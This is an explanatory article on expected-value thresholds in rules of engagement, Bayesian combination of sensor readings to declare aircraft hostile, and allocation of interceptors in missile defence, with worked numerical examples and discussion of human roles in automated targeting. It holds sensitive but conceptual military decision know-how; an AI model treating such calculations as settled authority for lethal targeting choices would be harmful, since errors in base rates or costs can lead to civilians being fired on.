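# Expected-value calculation in rules of engagement and its use in automated and AI-assisted targeting

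## Rules of engagement and the expected value of firing

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, against what and with whose approval a military force may fire. Armed forces issue them for peacetime patrols and peacekeeping as well as for war. Most contain no numbers, but deciding whether to fire is a choice under uncertainty. Decision theorists analyse such choices by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To apply this to an unknown aircraft, a crew would estimate the probability that it is hostile and how bad each possible mistake would be.

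A soldier deciding whether to fire can miss a threat, by failing to fire on a real enemy, or commit a wrongful engagement, by firing on a friend, a neutral or a civilian mistaken for an enemy. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, gave an American case of each. In Beirut in October 1983, marine sentries who had received contradictory rules reacted tentatively as a truck bomb approached their barracks, and the attack killed 241 marines and sailors. In Somalia in 1993, a US soldier killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, and later claimed that he had fired a warning shot, as the rules allowed. The court-martial panel that sentenced him for negligent homicide complained that nobody had stated the rules clearly to the soldiers.

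### Who issues the rules, and what they regulate

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules of engagement and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. The 2005 rules, still current in 2020, are largely secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Commanders at every level write further rules for their own missions. These must stay within their superiors' rules, and commanders must notify the Secretary if they tighten anything he has approved. The standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or a mission rule restricts it. No mission rule takes away a unit's right to defend itself.

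Other countries have their own rules and ideas of self-defence, which causes friction in coalitions. Commander Alan Cole of the Royal Navy and others prepared the Sanremo handbook as a reference for any nation to use.

The law of war sets an outer limit on rules of engagement, which are often stricter for non-legal reasons. The Army Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020) cites the wish to avoid escalation and the wish to influence world opinion. A commander may hold back further. Colonel Parks, an Army international lawyer who had helped to write such rules for more than a decade, gave an example in a 1989 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. In August 1981 an American naval force exercised in the Gulf of Sidra, which Libya claimed. International law permitted pre-emptive self-defence, and the rules for the exercise permitted fire at a show of hostile intent. The task force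 commander chose to wait for an actual attack, through some 30 intercepts of more than 100 Libyan fighters on the first day. The next morning two Libyan jets fired on two American F-14s, whose crews shot both down. At the time, a Libyan missile boat with a missile door open was within range of an American destroyer. The destroyer's crew had a firing solution and, on Parks's reading, every right to use it. They held fire, and the boat shut the door and left.

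Rules of engagement also differ from fire control, which covers aiming, timing and allocating weapons, though in practice the two mix. An order not to drop a certain munition within a set distance of friendly troops is based on a safety calculation about the weapon, but commanders routinely include such orders in their rules of engagement so that crews have one place to look.

The American rules allow force in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated people or property, including force used to impede the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of that kind. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and the person on the spot judges it from all the facts known at the time. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile,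 its members may be targeted because they belong to it, whatever their conduct, unless they surrender or are out of action through wounds or sickness.

A shooter must still establish what a contact is, a step soldiers call positive identification. At sea this is hardest in tense periods short of open war. Neutral ships and airliners keep their right of passage then, but a warship's crew must be ready to defend themselves against threats that may look much like them on a screen.

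### The basic threshold

*Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and Kelly, 1977), a manual written for the US Defense Department's research agency, reduced any decision to four elements: the available acts, their possible consequences, the value of each consequence and its probability. The decision whether to fire fits this scheme. The acts are to fire or to hold fire, and the contact is hostile with probability p. W is the loss from a wrongful engagement, M is the loss from a missed threat, and a correct decision has zero loss.

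Firing goes wrong only if the contact is not hostile, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Holding goes wrong only if the contact is hostile, so its expected cost is p × M. Firing is the cheaper act when

(1 − p) × W < p × M,

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M).

The right-hand side is the engagement threshold. If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 0.9. It is 0.5 if the two are equally bad, and 0.2 if a missed threat is four times as bad as a wrongful engagement.

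The threshold for firing depends only on the ratio of the two losses, which is best estimated separately from p. Intelligence that an attack is coming raises p for the contacts it concerns. If the ship would not survive a hit, M is higher and the threshold is lower. A captain who uses the same intelligence report both to raise p and to lower the threshold counts it twice.

The formula rests on three assumptions that seldom hold in the field: the decision-maker knows p, can weigh dead civilians, dead sailors and diplomatic damage on one scale, and must fire or hold immediately, without the option of looking again.

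The single scale is the most uncomfortable of these. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed an American and Afghan patrol at Ganjgal, Afghanistan. According to Amore (2013), in *Rules of Engagement*, a trapped Marine officer called for artillery, and superiors at the base refused because the target was too close to the village. He and three others died. Amore, a former Army platoon leader, holds the rules partly responsible. The Army's investigator faulted inadequate leadership at battalion level, but also found that leaders in the battle believed the rules were a constraint. One reprimanded officer denied that the rules had constrained him. Either way, any formula for that decision would have needed an exchange rate between the lives of villagers and those of the patrol. The legal rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military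 gain, does not set such a rate.

### Base rates and calibration

Suppose a force meets 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. The base rate, or prior probability, is the chance that a contact is hostile before anyone consults a sensor, which here is 1%. A sensor that flags 90% of hostile contacts and 5% of all others would flag 9 of the 10 hostile contacts and about 50 of the other 990. About 15% of the flagged contacts (9 of about 59) would therefore be hostile.

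So an alarm from a sensor that sounds excellent leaves p at 0.15, far below a threshold of 0.9 and below 0.5 as well. With W at nine times M, a crew that fired on every alarm would run up a total cost of about 450 times M. A crew that never fired at all would incur 10. The same sensor looks quite different where enemies are common:

| Hostiles among 1,000 contacts | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
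|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | about 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | about 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | about 95% |

Only in the last row does an alarm clear the threshold of 0.9. Nothing about the sensor has changed.

More sensors help if their errors are independent. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of hostility by 18 (90% divided by 5%), a factor called the likelihood ratio. From the base rate of 1%, a second alarm raises p to about 0.77 and a third to about 0.98. If two radars misread the same aircraft for the same reason, their alarms count as one.

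Even a properly calculated p may be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an operator rates contacts as 95% likely to be hostile, about 95 in 100 of them should turn out hostile. If only 70 do, the operator will fire under a threshold of 0.9 when holding would have had about a quarter of the expected loss. Barclay and colleagues devoted an appendix of their handbook to a scoring rule, a method of grading probability judgements against what later happened. Finding enough cases to grade is difficult in this field. A crew on peacetime patrol may never meet a hostile contact. Exercises supply plenty, but an exercise in which half the contacts attack trains people for the conditions in the bottom row of the table, when they may be about to deploy to those in the top row.

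### The value of waiting

The calculation changes if the crew can wait before deciding. With W still nine times M and p at 0.95, the crew should fire under the threshold formula, at an expected loss of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45 in units of M. But a second sensor, independent of the first evidence and with the error rates given above, could soon provide a reading. If the crew waits and acts on that reading, the sensor may still flag a contact that is not hostile (0.05 × 0.05 × 9, about 0.02) or fail to flag one that is (0.95 × 0.10 × 1, about 0.10). The expected loss falls to about 0.12, and the difference, about 0.33, is the value of the information.

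But waiting also carries a risk, because a hostile contact may strike first. If such a strike causes a loss of M, waiting is still better as long as the chance that a hostile contact attacks during the wait is below about 39%. A crew that fired as soon as p passed 0.9 would often have fired too early. For a missile in its last seconds of flight, the chance of an attack during the wait is near 100%, so the simple formula is correct.

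Rules that require positive identification settle this trade-off in advance. Over North Vietnam, American fighter crews had to identify a target by eye before shooting, because many other American aircraft and planes carrying foreign diplomats also flew over Hanoi and Haiphong. The requirement gave crews more information about the target but made them fire later and from closer range, since a pilot who must see an enemy has to come close enough for the enemy to see him.

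### Rules in words, and a dispute about arithmetic

Very few rules of engagement contain a probability. Parks argued in the U.S. Naval Institute article that the rules could not set in advance the point at which firing becomes automatic, except when an opponent fires first: "The line otherwise cannot be drawn because the line does not exist." He thought no written description could replace the judgement of the person on the scene.

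*Setting the Standard* (Lawlor and Lawlor, 1999), a study for the US Army Research Institute, proposed a firmer rule for peacekeepers, based mainly on the experience of American police. A soldier would ask three questions: does the threat have the ability to inflict harm, does it have the opportunity, and am I or a fellow soldier at risk of injury? Three yeses would authorise deadly force in every operation. The rule is easy to remember, as intended, but it does not remove the threshold, because the soldier has only a probability to go on and must decide how sure to be before answering yes.

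When rules of engagement include numbers, they are usually simple limits, such as a distance from friendly troops or a casualty cut-off value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval.

A committee advising on the Marine Corps disagreed about whether small-unit leaders should attempt expected-value reasoning, as the National Research Council's *Improving the Decision Making Abilities of Small Unit Leaders* (2012) reports. The majority argued that the theory requires a decision maker to know all the alternatives and their consequences, or at least the probabilities of those consequences, which is often impossible in practice. They wrote that training methods and decision aids based on the theory had neither improved decisions nor been widely adopted in the field. They preferred models of how experienced people decide. In the best known of these,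 recognition-primed decision making, a commander matches the situation to a familiar pattern, imagines the usual response playing out and, if it seems to work, acts without comparing options. In interviews with fireground commanders, researchers found this strategy in 80 to 90% of the decisions studied.

Two members, Alan Washburn and Steven Kornguth, answered in an appendix, the National Research Council's *Dissenting Opinion* (2012). They cited the theorem, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximising an expected value. They pointed out that engineers and planners use such calculations to run electric grids, place fire stations and plan missile defences. Washburn and Kornguth granted that stress degrades human reasoning and that some attempts to apply the method fail. But they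 thought the majority gave these problems far too much weight, and that rationality should stay the default "even in the midst of battle".

The two sides may be discussing different decisions. The dissenters' successes come from problems that repeat, or that planners have time to work on with good data, while the majority's evidence concerns people with little time. That evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the figure of 80 to 90% measures how often commanders decided by recognition, not how often they were right. The majority did not reject calculation altogether. They suggested that a handheld aid could show a leader the probability of damage to a target and to the buildings around it, but warned that an aid working from a mistaken picture of the situation might be worse than none. Martins had already noted that soldiers under pressure to shoot cannot stop to apply decision theory,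 while the senior leaders who choose how to guide them can. Calculation therefore seems most defensible when it is done by whoever writes the rule or designs the aid, well before the contact appears.

### Advice, initiation and veto

When a machine does the calculation, it matters how the result is used. The same estimate of p could go into a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system. A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or assesses targets for a person who decides. The handheld damage map would be one. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

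Human involvement comes in degrees. A person may initiate each attack, or may monitor a system that fires by itself, with the power to stop it. The system may also run with nobody in a position to intervene. The first two arrangements can look alike on paper because both have an operator at a console, but they fail differently when that operator is overloaded or distracted. If the operator must initiate each attack, the weapon does not fire, and the likely error is a missed threat. If the operator only monitors, the weapon still fires, and any wrongful engagement goes ahead. The power to stop an attack also adds little unless the operator has time, before the weapon fires, to learn something the system has not already taken into account.

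## A least-cost rule for declaring an aircraft hostile

The threshold formula for firing takes p, the probability that a contact is hostile, as given. An air-defence crew first has to estimate p, usually from several imperfect sources that may conflict. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, showed how to calculate p for an aircraft and use it to decide whether to declare the aircraft hostile. He wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon's air and missile defence planners. It builds on his 1989 idea of "objective rules of engagement", in which a force derives its identification rules from data on how well its sensors perform. The 1999 paper adds the cost of each kind of mistake, which lets a commander choose among those rules.

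The crew decides which of five labels to give the aircraft: hostile, unknown-assume enemy, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume friend, or friend. Ralston borrowed these labels from a system then in development for Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement.

### Four sources and 54 combined readings

The example combines four sources. An electronic query asks the aircraft's transponder for a friendly reply. An observer looks at the aircraft's type and markings. A radar recognition system tries to identify it without its cooperation, and a data network passes on what other units have reported. For each source, a table gives the probability of every possible reading from a true friend and from a true hostile. The numbers are arbitrary and describe no real equipment. Dividing the hostile column by the friend column gives the likelihood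 ratio:

| Source | Reading | If friend | If hostile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder query | friendly reply | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| | no reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Observer | friend | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| | hostile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| | cannot tell | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Radar recognition | friend | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| | hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| | cannot tell | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
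| Data network | friend | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | hostile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| | no identity | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

A "no identity" reading can also be evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The network usually identifies friendly aircraft, so this reading is three times as probable from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. That makes it almost as strong evidence as an explicit report of a hostile.

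If the sources err independently, their ratios multiply. The transponder query has two possible readings, and the observer, radar and network have three each, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, or states. The most incriminating state is no reply to the query, with the observer, radar and network all reporting a hostile. Its ratio is 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270. If only the network's report changes, to no identity for the aircraft, the ratio is 202.5. In the next state down, the observer cannot tell but the radar and network both report a hostile, and the ratio is 54. In the lowest-ranked state, all four sources indicate a friend, a combination about 1,700 times more probable from a friend than from a hostile.

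### The trade-off curve

A complete rule must specify, for each of the 54 states, whether to declare the aircraft hostile. That allows 2 to the power of 54 different rules, more than 10 million billion. Ralston needed to consider only 55 of them. The most cautious rule is never to declare hostile. The next declares hostile only in the state with the highest likelihood ratio, the one after that adds the second-highest, and so on until the rule covers every state. No other rule using the same sources can catch more hostiles than one of these without also declaring more friends hostile. Plotted together, the 55 rules form a curve like the one radar engineers use to trade detections against false alarms. The sensor tables give its first few points:

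| States declared hostile | Lowest ratio included | Hostiles declared hostile | Friends declared hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 270 | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 202.5 | 12.8% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 54 | 15.0% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 49.1 | 20.4% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 40.5 | 28.5% | 0.41% |
| 6 | 36.8 | 48.7% | 0.96% |

Forces have traditionally written such rules in words. Ralston gives the example of engaging only if the observer or the radar indicates a hostile and neither the transponder nor the network indicates a friend. On his tables, that rule would catch 55.6% of hostiles and 1.74% of friends, while engaging on the 11 highest-ranked states would catch 55.9% of hostiles and 1.62% of friends. The verbal rule is only slightly worse on both counts, and an experienced officer could have written it without any mathematics. Its main weakness is that it does not change with the mix of aircraft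 in the sky or with how bad the commander thinks a mistake would be.

### The threshold

The curve does not indicate where to stop. For that, take one combined reading and compare the label "hostile" with the next one down, "unknown-assume enemy". Let W now be the extra cost of calling a friend hostile instead of assumed enemy, and M the extra cost of calling a hostile assumed enemy instead of hostile. Calling the aircraft hostile has the lower expected cost when

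(share of friends) × (probability of the reading from a friend) × W < (share of hostiles) × (probability of the reading from a hostile) × M,

which rearranges to

likelihood ratio > (friends / hostiles) × (W / M).

Ralston reached the same threshold by calculus, using the fact that when the total cost is at its lowest, a small shift in the boundary between two labels barely changes that cost. He then repeated the step for the other three boundaries.

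Ralston's formula has a sign error in the released scan of the paper. The lower bracket subtracts the cost of the wrong label from the cost of the right one, with no minus sign in front to compensate, so the threshold comes out negative. Every likelihood ratio exceeds a negative number, so a system programmed with the formula as it stands would declare every aircraft hostile. The thresholds in his worked example are positive, so he evidently calculated with the right sign, and the scan may have dropped it.

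The formula ranks the states using only sensor performance and sets the threshold using only costs and the base rate. A force could therefore keep its sensor tables and move the threshold as the campaign changed.

### The worked example

Ralston assumed that 90% of the aircraft are friends and that the worst error is to call a friend hostile. The resulting threshold for "hostile" is 81. Since there are nine friends for every hostile, this implies that W is nine times M. Only the two states with ratios of 270 and 202.5 pass. The thresholds for the other labels are 6.3, 1.8 and 0.9, and the labels come out as follows:

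| Label | True friends | True hostiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.06% | 12.8% |
| Unknown-assume enemy | 4.4% | 64.7% |
| Unknown evaluated | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Unknown-assume friend | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Friend | 88.3% | 8.7% |

Friends are very safe under this rule, but the crew would engage only about one hostile in eight based on these readings. Most of the rest would be labelled "unknown-assume enemy", and nearly 9% would pass as friends. No other rule would have a lower expected cost with these sensors, this base rate and these costs.

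If 99% of the aircraft are friends, which Ralston thought could happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the threshold rises to 99 × 9 = 891. No state reaches it, so the least-cost rule is never to declare an aircraft hostile. Even the state with a ratio of 270 would leave a 27% chance that the aircraft was a friend. If there are equal numbers of friends and hostiles, the threshold is 9. Eleven states reach it, and the crew would declare 56% of hostiles and 1.6% of friends hostile.

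The costs do not have to be very exact in this example. No state has a ratio between 54 and 202.5, so any threshold in that gap produces the same hostile declarations. With 90% friends, a staff that thought W was seven times M would declare the same aircraft hostile as a staff that thought it was 20 times M. The gap happens to exist in these tables. Lower in the ranking, the ratios are closer together, and a modest change in cost would alter which states lead to a hostile declaration.

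### An out-of-date base rate

The base rate deserves more worry than the costs, because it can change tenfold within days. Suppose a staff sets the threshold at 81 for a sky with 90% friends, and nobody resets it as the enemy air force disappears. For every 10,000 contacts, the rule would then perform like this:

| True share of friends | Friends declared hostile | Hostiles declared hostile | Friends among those declared hostile |
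|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 128 | 4% |
| 99% | 5.9 | 12.8 | 32% |
| 99.9% | 6.0 | 1.3 | 82% |

An individual friend faces the same danger in every row, 6 in 10,000. By the last row, the benefit has almost vanished because hardly any hostiles remain to be caught. Measured in units of M, the rule then costs 54 in friends declared hostile and saves 1.3. Operators who had learned during the first week that a "hostile" label was right 96% of the time would now be wrong about four times in five if they trusted it.

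Recalculating the threshold takes one multiplication, and Ralston noted that a staff needs to do it only once for each new set of costs and base rates. But someone has to notice that the old threshold no longer applies. One sign would be the drop in hostile declarations, from about 134 to 7 per 10,000 contacts. A single crew might not see enough aircraft to notice the drop, so someone who can see the whole theatre should watch for it.

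### Sources that repeat one another

Ralston added three more independent sources to his example: whether the aircraft keeps to the corridors, speeds and altitudes assigned to friendly traffic, where it took off, and whether anyone has seen it take hostile action. None of them separates friends from hostiles especially well. Yet adding them cuts the share of friends labeled hostile from about 1% to about 0.2% at the point where half of all hostiles are labeled hostile. Multiplying through the new tables gives the strongest combined reading a ratio of 9,900, which would pass the threshold even if 99.9% of aircraft were friends.

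Ralston assumed the sources were independent to keep the example simple, and he identified the data network as the source most likely to break that assumption. Its reports may be based on earlier sightings or electronic identifications, the same kinds of evidence a crew gathers itself.

In the extreme case, the network only repeats the reading from radar recognition. Its factor of 4 should then be dropped, which lowers the ratio from 270 to 67.5 and changes the label from "hostile" to "unknown-assume enemy". The probability that the aircraft is hostile is 88%, not the 97% the crew believes. No combination of readings would now reach the 81 needed to declare an aircraft hostile. The combination with a ratio of 202.5 requires the radar to report a hostile while the network has no identity, which cannot happen if the network copies the radar. A crew that kept using the original figures would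 declare 0.2% of friends hostile, more than three times the expected 0.06%. It would have little reason to suspect an error, because agreement among four sources looks like confirmation.

Correlation between two sources is easy to include once someone has measured it, since a joint table can replace the two separate ones. Ralston left partial correlation for later research. *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion* (Mindrup, 2005), a US Air Force thesis that builds on Ralston's curve, reviews earlier mathematical work by Robinson and Aboutalib on a further difficulty. If two sensors' errors are linked, choosing a label from each sensor separately and then combining the labels will not in general give the least-cost result, because the best way to label with one sensor depends on the other's data.

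### A base rate known only as a range

Intelligence staffs rarely know the share of friendly aircraft to the nearest percentage point. If they know only that it is between 90% and 99%, the threshold could be anywhere between 81 and 891. With the most incriminating reading, the probability that the aircraft is hostile is then between 73% and 97%. The crew needs 90%, which falls within that range, so the formula can't determine whether to declare the aircraft hostile.

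Commanders often settle such cases by assuming the worst. Waldenström, Ekenberg and Danielsson (2009), in *Threat and Control in Military Decision Making*, interviewed nine current and former Swedish navy officers, including a former head of the navy. Six treated uncertainty as nearly the same as threat, and four dealt with it by planning against the worst plausible enemy. According to the study, such a plan may fail in every other case, or no plan may be good enough for the worst one. When the decision is how to label an aircraft, the worst case also depends on which error the officer fears more. An officer who fears missing an attacker would assume 90% friends and declare the aircraft hostile, while one who fears shooting down a friend would assume 99% and never declare any aircraft hostile.

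As an alternative, Waldenström and colleagues proposed a calculation for comparing courses of action in which any probability or value can be an interval. Planners first discard any option with too high a chance of a disastrous outcome, then compare the expected values of the rest. According to the study, using intervals often leaves too many options to choose from. Planners then shrink all the intervals towards central values and check whether one option becomes better than the others, on the view that the ends of an interval are less reliable than its middle.

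This probably would not fix the aircraft example. The middle of 90% to 99% is 94.5% friends, which gives a threshold of about 155, so both of the top states pass. Written as a ratio, the same range is 9 to 99 friends per hostile. Its middle is 54, which gives a threshold of 486, and no state passes. Whether the crew may fire would depend on whether a staff officer had written the estimate as a percentage or as a ratio. It would be more honest to report the range itself and say that the answer changes at about 97% friends. The intelligence staff would then at least know to work on whether the true share is above or below that figure.

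### Leaving an aircraft undeclared

Some commanders would rather cap errors than assign them numerical values, and Ralston described a variant for them. The staff might require, for example, that fewer than 1% of friends be labeled "hostile" and fewer than 1% of hostiles be labeled "friend". The crew works down from the top of the ranking declaring hostile, and up from the bottom declaring friend, until it reaches each cap. It makes no declaration in between. Ralston warned that with mediocre sensors such a system would give no answer much of the time. On his four-source tables, the caps would leave about 37% of friends and half of hostiles undeclared.

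The caps limit the share of friends declared hostile, but not the share of hostile declarations that are wrong, which also depends on the base rate. If 99% of aircraft are friends, the capped rule would still declare 49% of hostiles hostile, and about two-thirds of the aircraft it declared hostile would be friends. At the same base rate, the least-cost rule would declare no aircraft hostile.

Mindrup kept the costs and added one for making no declaration. A subject-matter expert set the cost of declaring a friend hostile at 10, of missing a hostile at 5 and of making no declaration at 1. Two automatic classifiers each estimated the probability that a target was hostile, and estimates close to 50% counted as undeclared. In an easy test problem with equal numbers of friends and hostiles, the expected cost was 0.575 when the classifiers had to decide every case. It fell to 0.41 when they could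 leave a few close cases undeclared, and rose to 2.5 when they left every case undeclared.

In the same test, some of the tied least-cost rules would have declared a target hostile when both classifiers had labelled it a friend. The likely reason is that this combination hardly ever occurred in such an easy problem, so its label did not affect the total cost. Mindrup moved such combinations to "undeclared" using a procedure he called, with some irony, the political correctness heuristic. The correction was sensible because a minimum-cost search assigns a label even to combinations that are missing from its data.

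### Who supplies the numbers

Ralston expected sensor performance to be the hardest input to obtain. It varies with range and probably with altitude and viewing angle, and he thought a complete programme of measurements was unlikely. In the meantime, a panel of experts could fill in the tables. The base rate would come from intelligence. The costs would rest heavily on "subjective command judgments", including what the attackers carry, how vulnerable their targets are and the political consequences of shooting down a friendly aircraft. He thought removing the subjective element entirely was probably impossible.

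He argued for calculating anyway because existing rules already contain such judgements, in a form nobody can inspect. His verbal rule, for example, permits an engagement even when the observer has identified the aircraft as a friend, provided that the radar indicates a hostile, the transponder gives no reply and the network has no identity. The likelihood ratio for that state is 8.1, so if 90% of aircraft are friends, this one is slightly more likely to be a friend than a hostile. Firing then makes sense only if missing a hostile is worse than engaging a friend. A commander might believe that in some wars, but people who read and accept the verbal rule would probably not realise that it assumes this.

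Kim (2008), in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, avoided relying on costs because they are subjective. He recommended choosing the sensor settings that give the most accurate labels, partly because those settings usually also had the lowest cost in his simulations. But choosing settings by accuracy also involves a judgement about costs, because it treats both mistakes as equally bad. If 99.9% of aircraft are friends, a system that labels every aircraft a friend is 99.9% accurate, even though it misses every hostile one.

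A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described combat identification as a set of tools for the field commander, who should set the rules of engagement to suit the situation. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, which Stroscher and Schneider presented at a NATO symposium in October 2000, describes a German prototype. The prototype followed a draft NATO standard and had been tested with live and simulated data at an air-defence control centre. Staff prepare a table of losses in advance for each situation, defined by such facts as the alert state and the aircraft's position. The software multiplies the likelihoods from all sources, applies the base rates once, and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss to an operator.

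The two engineers reported that imprecise base rates caused no problem as long as the sensors were known and contributed something. They gave no figures, and in Ralston's example, raising the share of friendly aircraft from 90% to 99% eliminates every hostile declaration. They also found that live data differed from what the specifications had suggested, which supports Ralston's worry about sensor tables. Like him, they assumed independent sources. The later edition of the standard, *STANAG 4162* (2009), which NATO has since replaced, has a chapter on combining dependent sources.

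### Identities that nobody listed

Ralston's tables have two columns, friend and hostile, and neutrals count as friends. But a neutral aircraft may not look like a friend on every sensor. Suppose it never returns a friendly reply but otherwise looks like a friend. Silence is then slightly more probable from the neutral than from a hostile, and the ratio of 270 falls to 108 for this kind of aircraft. Because the friend column is an average over everything that is not an enemy, it gives the least protection to unusual aircraft in that group.

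In *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, Farrell (2022) of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory objected more broadly to methods that divide all the probability among the identities on a list. He gave an example from medicine. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a migraine, another is 99% sure of allergies, and each allows a 1% chance of a stroke. Standard Bayesian combination gives a stroke a probability of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis neither doctor ruled out. The transferable belief model, which Farrell adapted to targets, assigns 0.01% to a stroke and 99.99% to something outside the list.

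That 99.99% would be a useful warning to a crew that its sources contradict each other or that the list is incomplete. But the warning can disappear at the last step, when the model converts beliefs into probabilities for a decision by dividing them by the total belief left on the list. In the medical example, it divides 0.01% by 0.01%, which gives the stroke a probability of 100% again. The method therefore protects a crew only if the display or the firing rule also uses the conflict figure. A Bayesian could get some of the same protection by adding a third column for "anything else", but someone would have to invent its probabilities.

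Farrell also addressed whether the evidence belongs to the aircraft at all, a problem that Ralston's paper leaves out. If an enemy and a civilian aircraft cross paths on the screen, the system may lose track of which is which. Farrell's method then attaches the ambiguous identity to both tracks until new evidence separates them. If one turns out to be the civilian, the other must be the enemy. Without this step, a crew could apply a sound likelihood ratio to the wrong aircraft.

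*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) still starts from the same test, comparing a likelihood ratio with a threshold made of costs and base rates. In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Bayes Risk-Based Radar Resource Management for Joint Multi-Target Track Maintenance and Classification*, Jaspers (2026) applied the costs earlier, to decide where a radar should look. The user enters the cost of each possible mistake in a table, and the software gives more radar time to the targets for which another look is expected to reduce the cost most. In simulations, this cut the accumulated cost by up to about 30% compared with an equal division of time. The software plans only one step ahead, which Jaspers saw as its main limitation.

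## Allocating interceptors in missile defence

An air-defence crew that detects a ballistic missile rarely has to ask whose it is. *Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework* (Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues, 2002) classifies an object as a threat if it rises above the atmosphere on a ballistic path and will probably fall on something the force cares about. Aircraft and cruise missiles can turn, which makes it much harder to judge whether they are a threat. With ballistic missiles, the harder problem is often how to divide a battery's limited supply of interceptors among the incoming missiles, given that any interceptor may miss. Operations researchers call this weapon-target assignment.

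### Dividing interceptors among threats

Each threat has a value V, the damage it would do if it got through. If an interceptor kills with probability p and the misses are independent, then n interceptors all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The task is to choose the numbers n₁, n₂ and so on, within the available stock, to minimise

V₁ × (1 − p₁)^n₁ + V₂ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ + …

Suppose two missiles are approaching, one with a value of 10 and the other with a value of 4. The battery has four interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill. The expected loss depends on the split, and the last column shows what happens if someone raises the first value to 40:

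| Interceptors at first and second missile | Loss, values 10 and 4 | Loss, values 40 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4.08 | 4.32 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.47 | 2.28 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.26 | 3.96 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.11 | 12.11 |
| 0 and 4 | 10.03 | 40.03 |

The best allocation is two interceptors per missile with the original values, but three for the first missile and one for the second with the new ones. The best split changes once the first value passes about 13.3, a third above the original. The second missile then gets through 30% of the time instead of 9%, so the people it threatens face more than three times the risk, although nothing about either missile or the interceptors has changed.

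A battery can find the best split without comparing all of them by assigning each interceptor in turn to the missile where it most reduces the expected loss. The first interceptor sent at the missile worth 10 reduces the expected loss by 7, the second by 2.1 and the third by 0.63. For the missile worth 4, the reductions are 2.8, 0.84 and 0.25. The four largest reductions are 7, 2.8, 2.1 and 0.84, so each missile gets two interceptors. This marginal-return rule always finds the best split when the interceptors are identical, because each additional interceptor sent at a threat reduces the expected loss by less than the one before. Choosing the largest remaining reduction each time therefore gives the largest possible total.

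The formula limits the number of interceptors but assigns no cost to firing one. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of each weapon fired to the expected loss. If saving an interceptor for a later raid is worth 1 in the example, the fourth one should not be fired, because firing it gains only 0.84. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) keeps the cost of weapons as a separate objective, which gives a commander a range of efficient trade-offs instead of one answer.

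### When the interceptors differ

The marginal-return rule can fail badly if the interceptors are not alike. In a simple example, two missiles are worth 10 each. Interceptor A has a 0.9 chance of stopping the first missile and a 0.8 chance of stopping the second, while interceptor B has a 0.8 chance against the first and 0.1 against the second. The largest immediate gain comes from sending A at the first missile, but this leaves B for the second and gives an expected loss of 10. Sending B at the first and A at the second would reduce the expected loss to 4.

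To guarantee the best answer, a computer may have to consider how each weapon's assignment affects the others. With 20 different interceptors and 20 threats, there are about 10^26 ways to assign every interceptor. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved the general problem NP-complete, as *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) notes, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case exactly in a practical time. The paper showed that if the number of targets is fixed, a computer can efficiently get as close to the best answer as the user likes.

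Most practical methods quickly find a good answer that may not be the best one. Mammadov and colleagues designed a method for batteries or drones with no central computer. Each unit calculates how much each possible reassignment of its own weapons would reduce the total loss, and sends the others a ranked list of bids. All units then accept the best bid, delete any bid that involves the same weapon or the same targets, and continue down the list. Bids that share no target affect separate terms of the formula, so their gains add up exactly and the units can accept many in one round. The process stops when no single reassignment would reduce the loss. In the two-interceptor example it would stop at a loss of 10, because reaching the better result requires both interceptors to swap targets at once.

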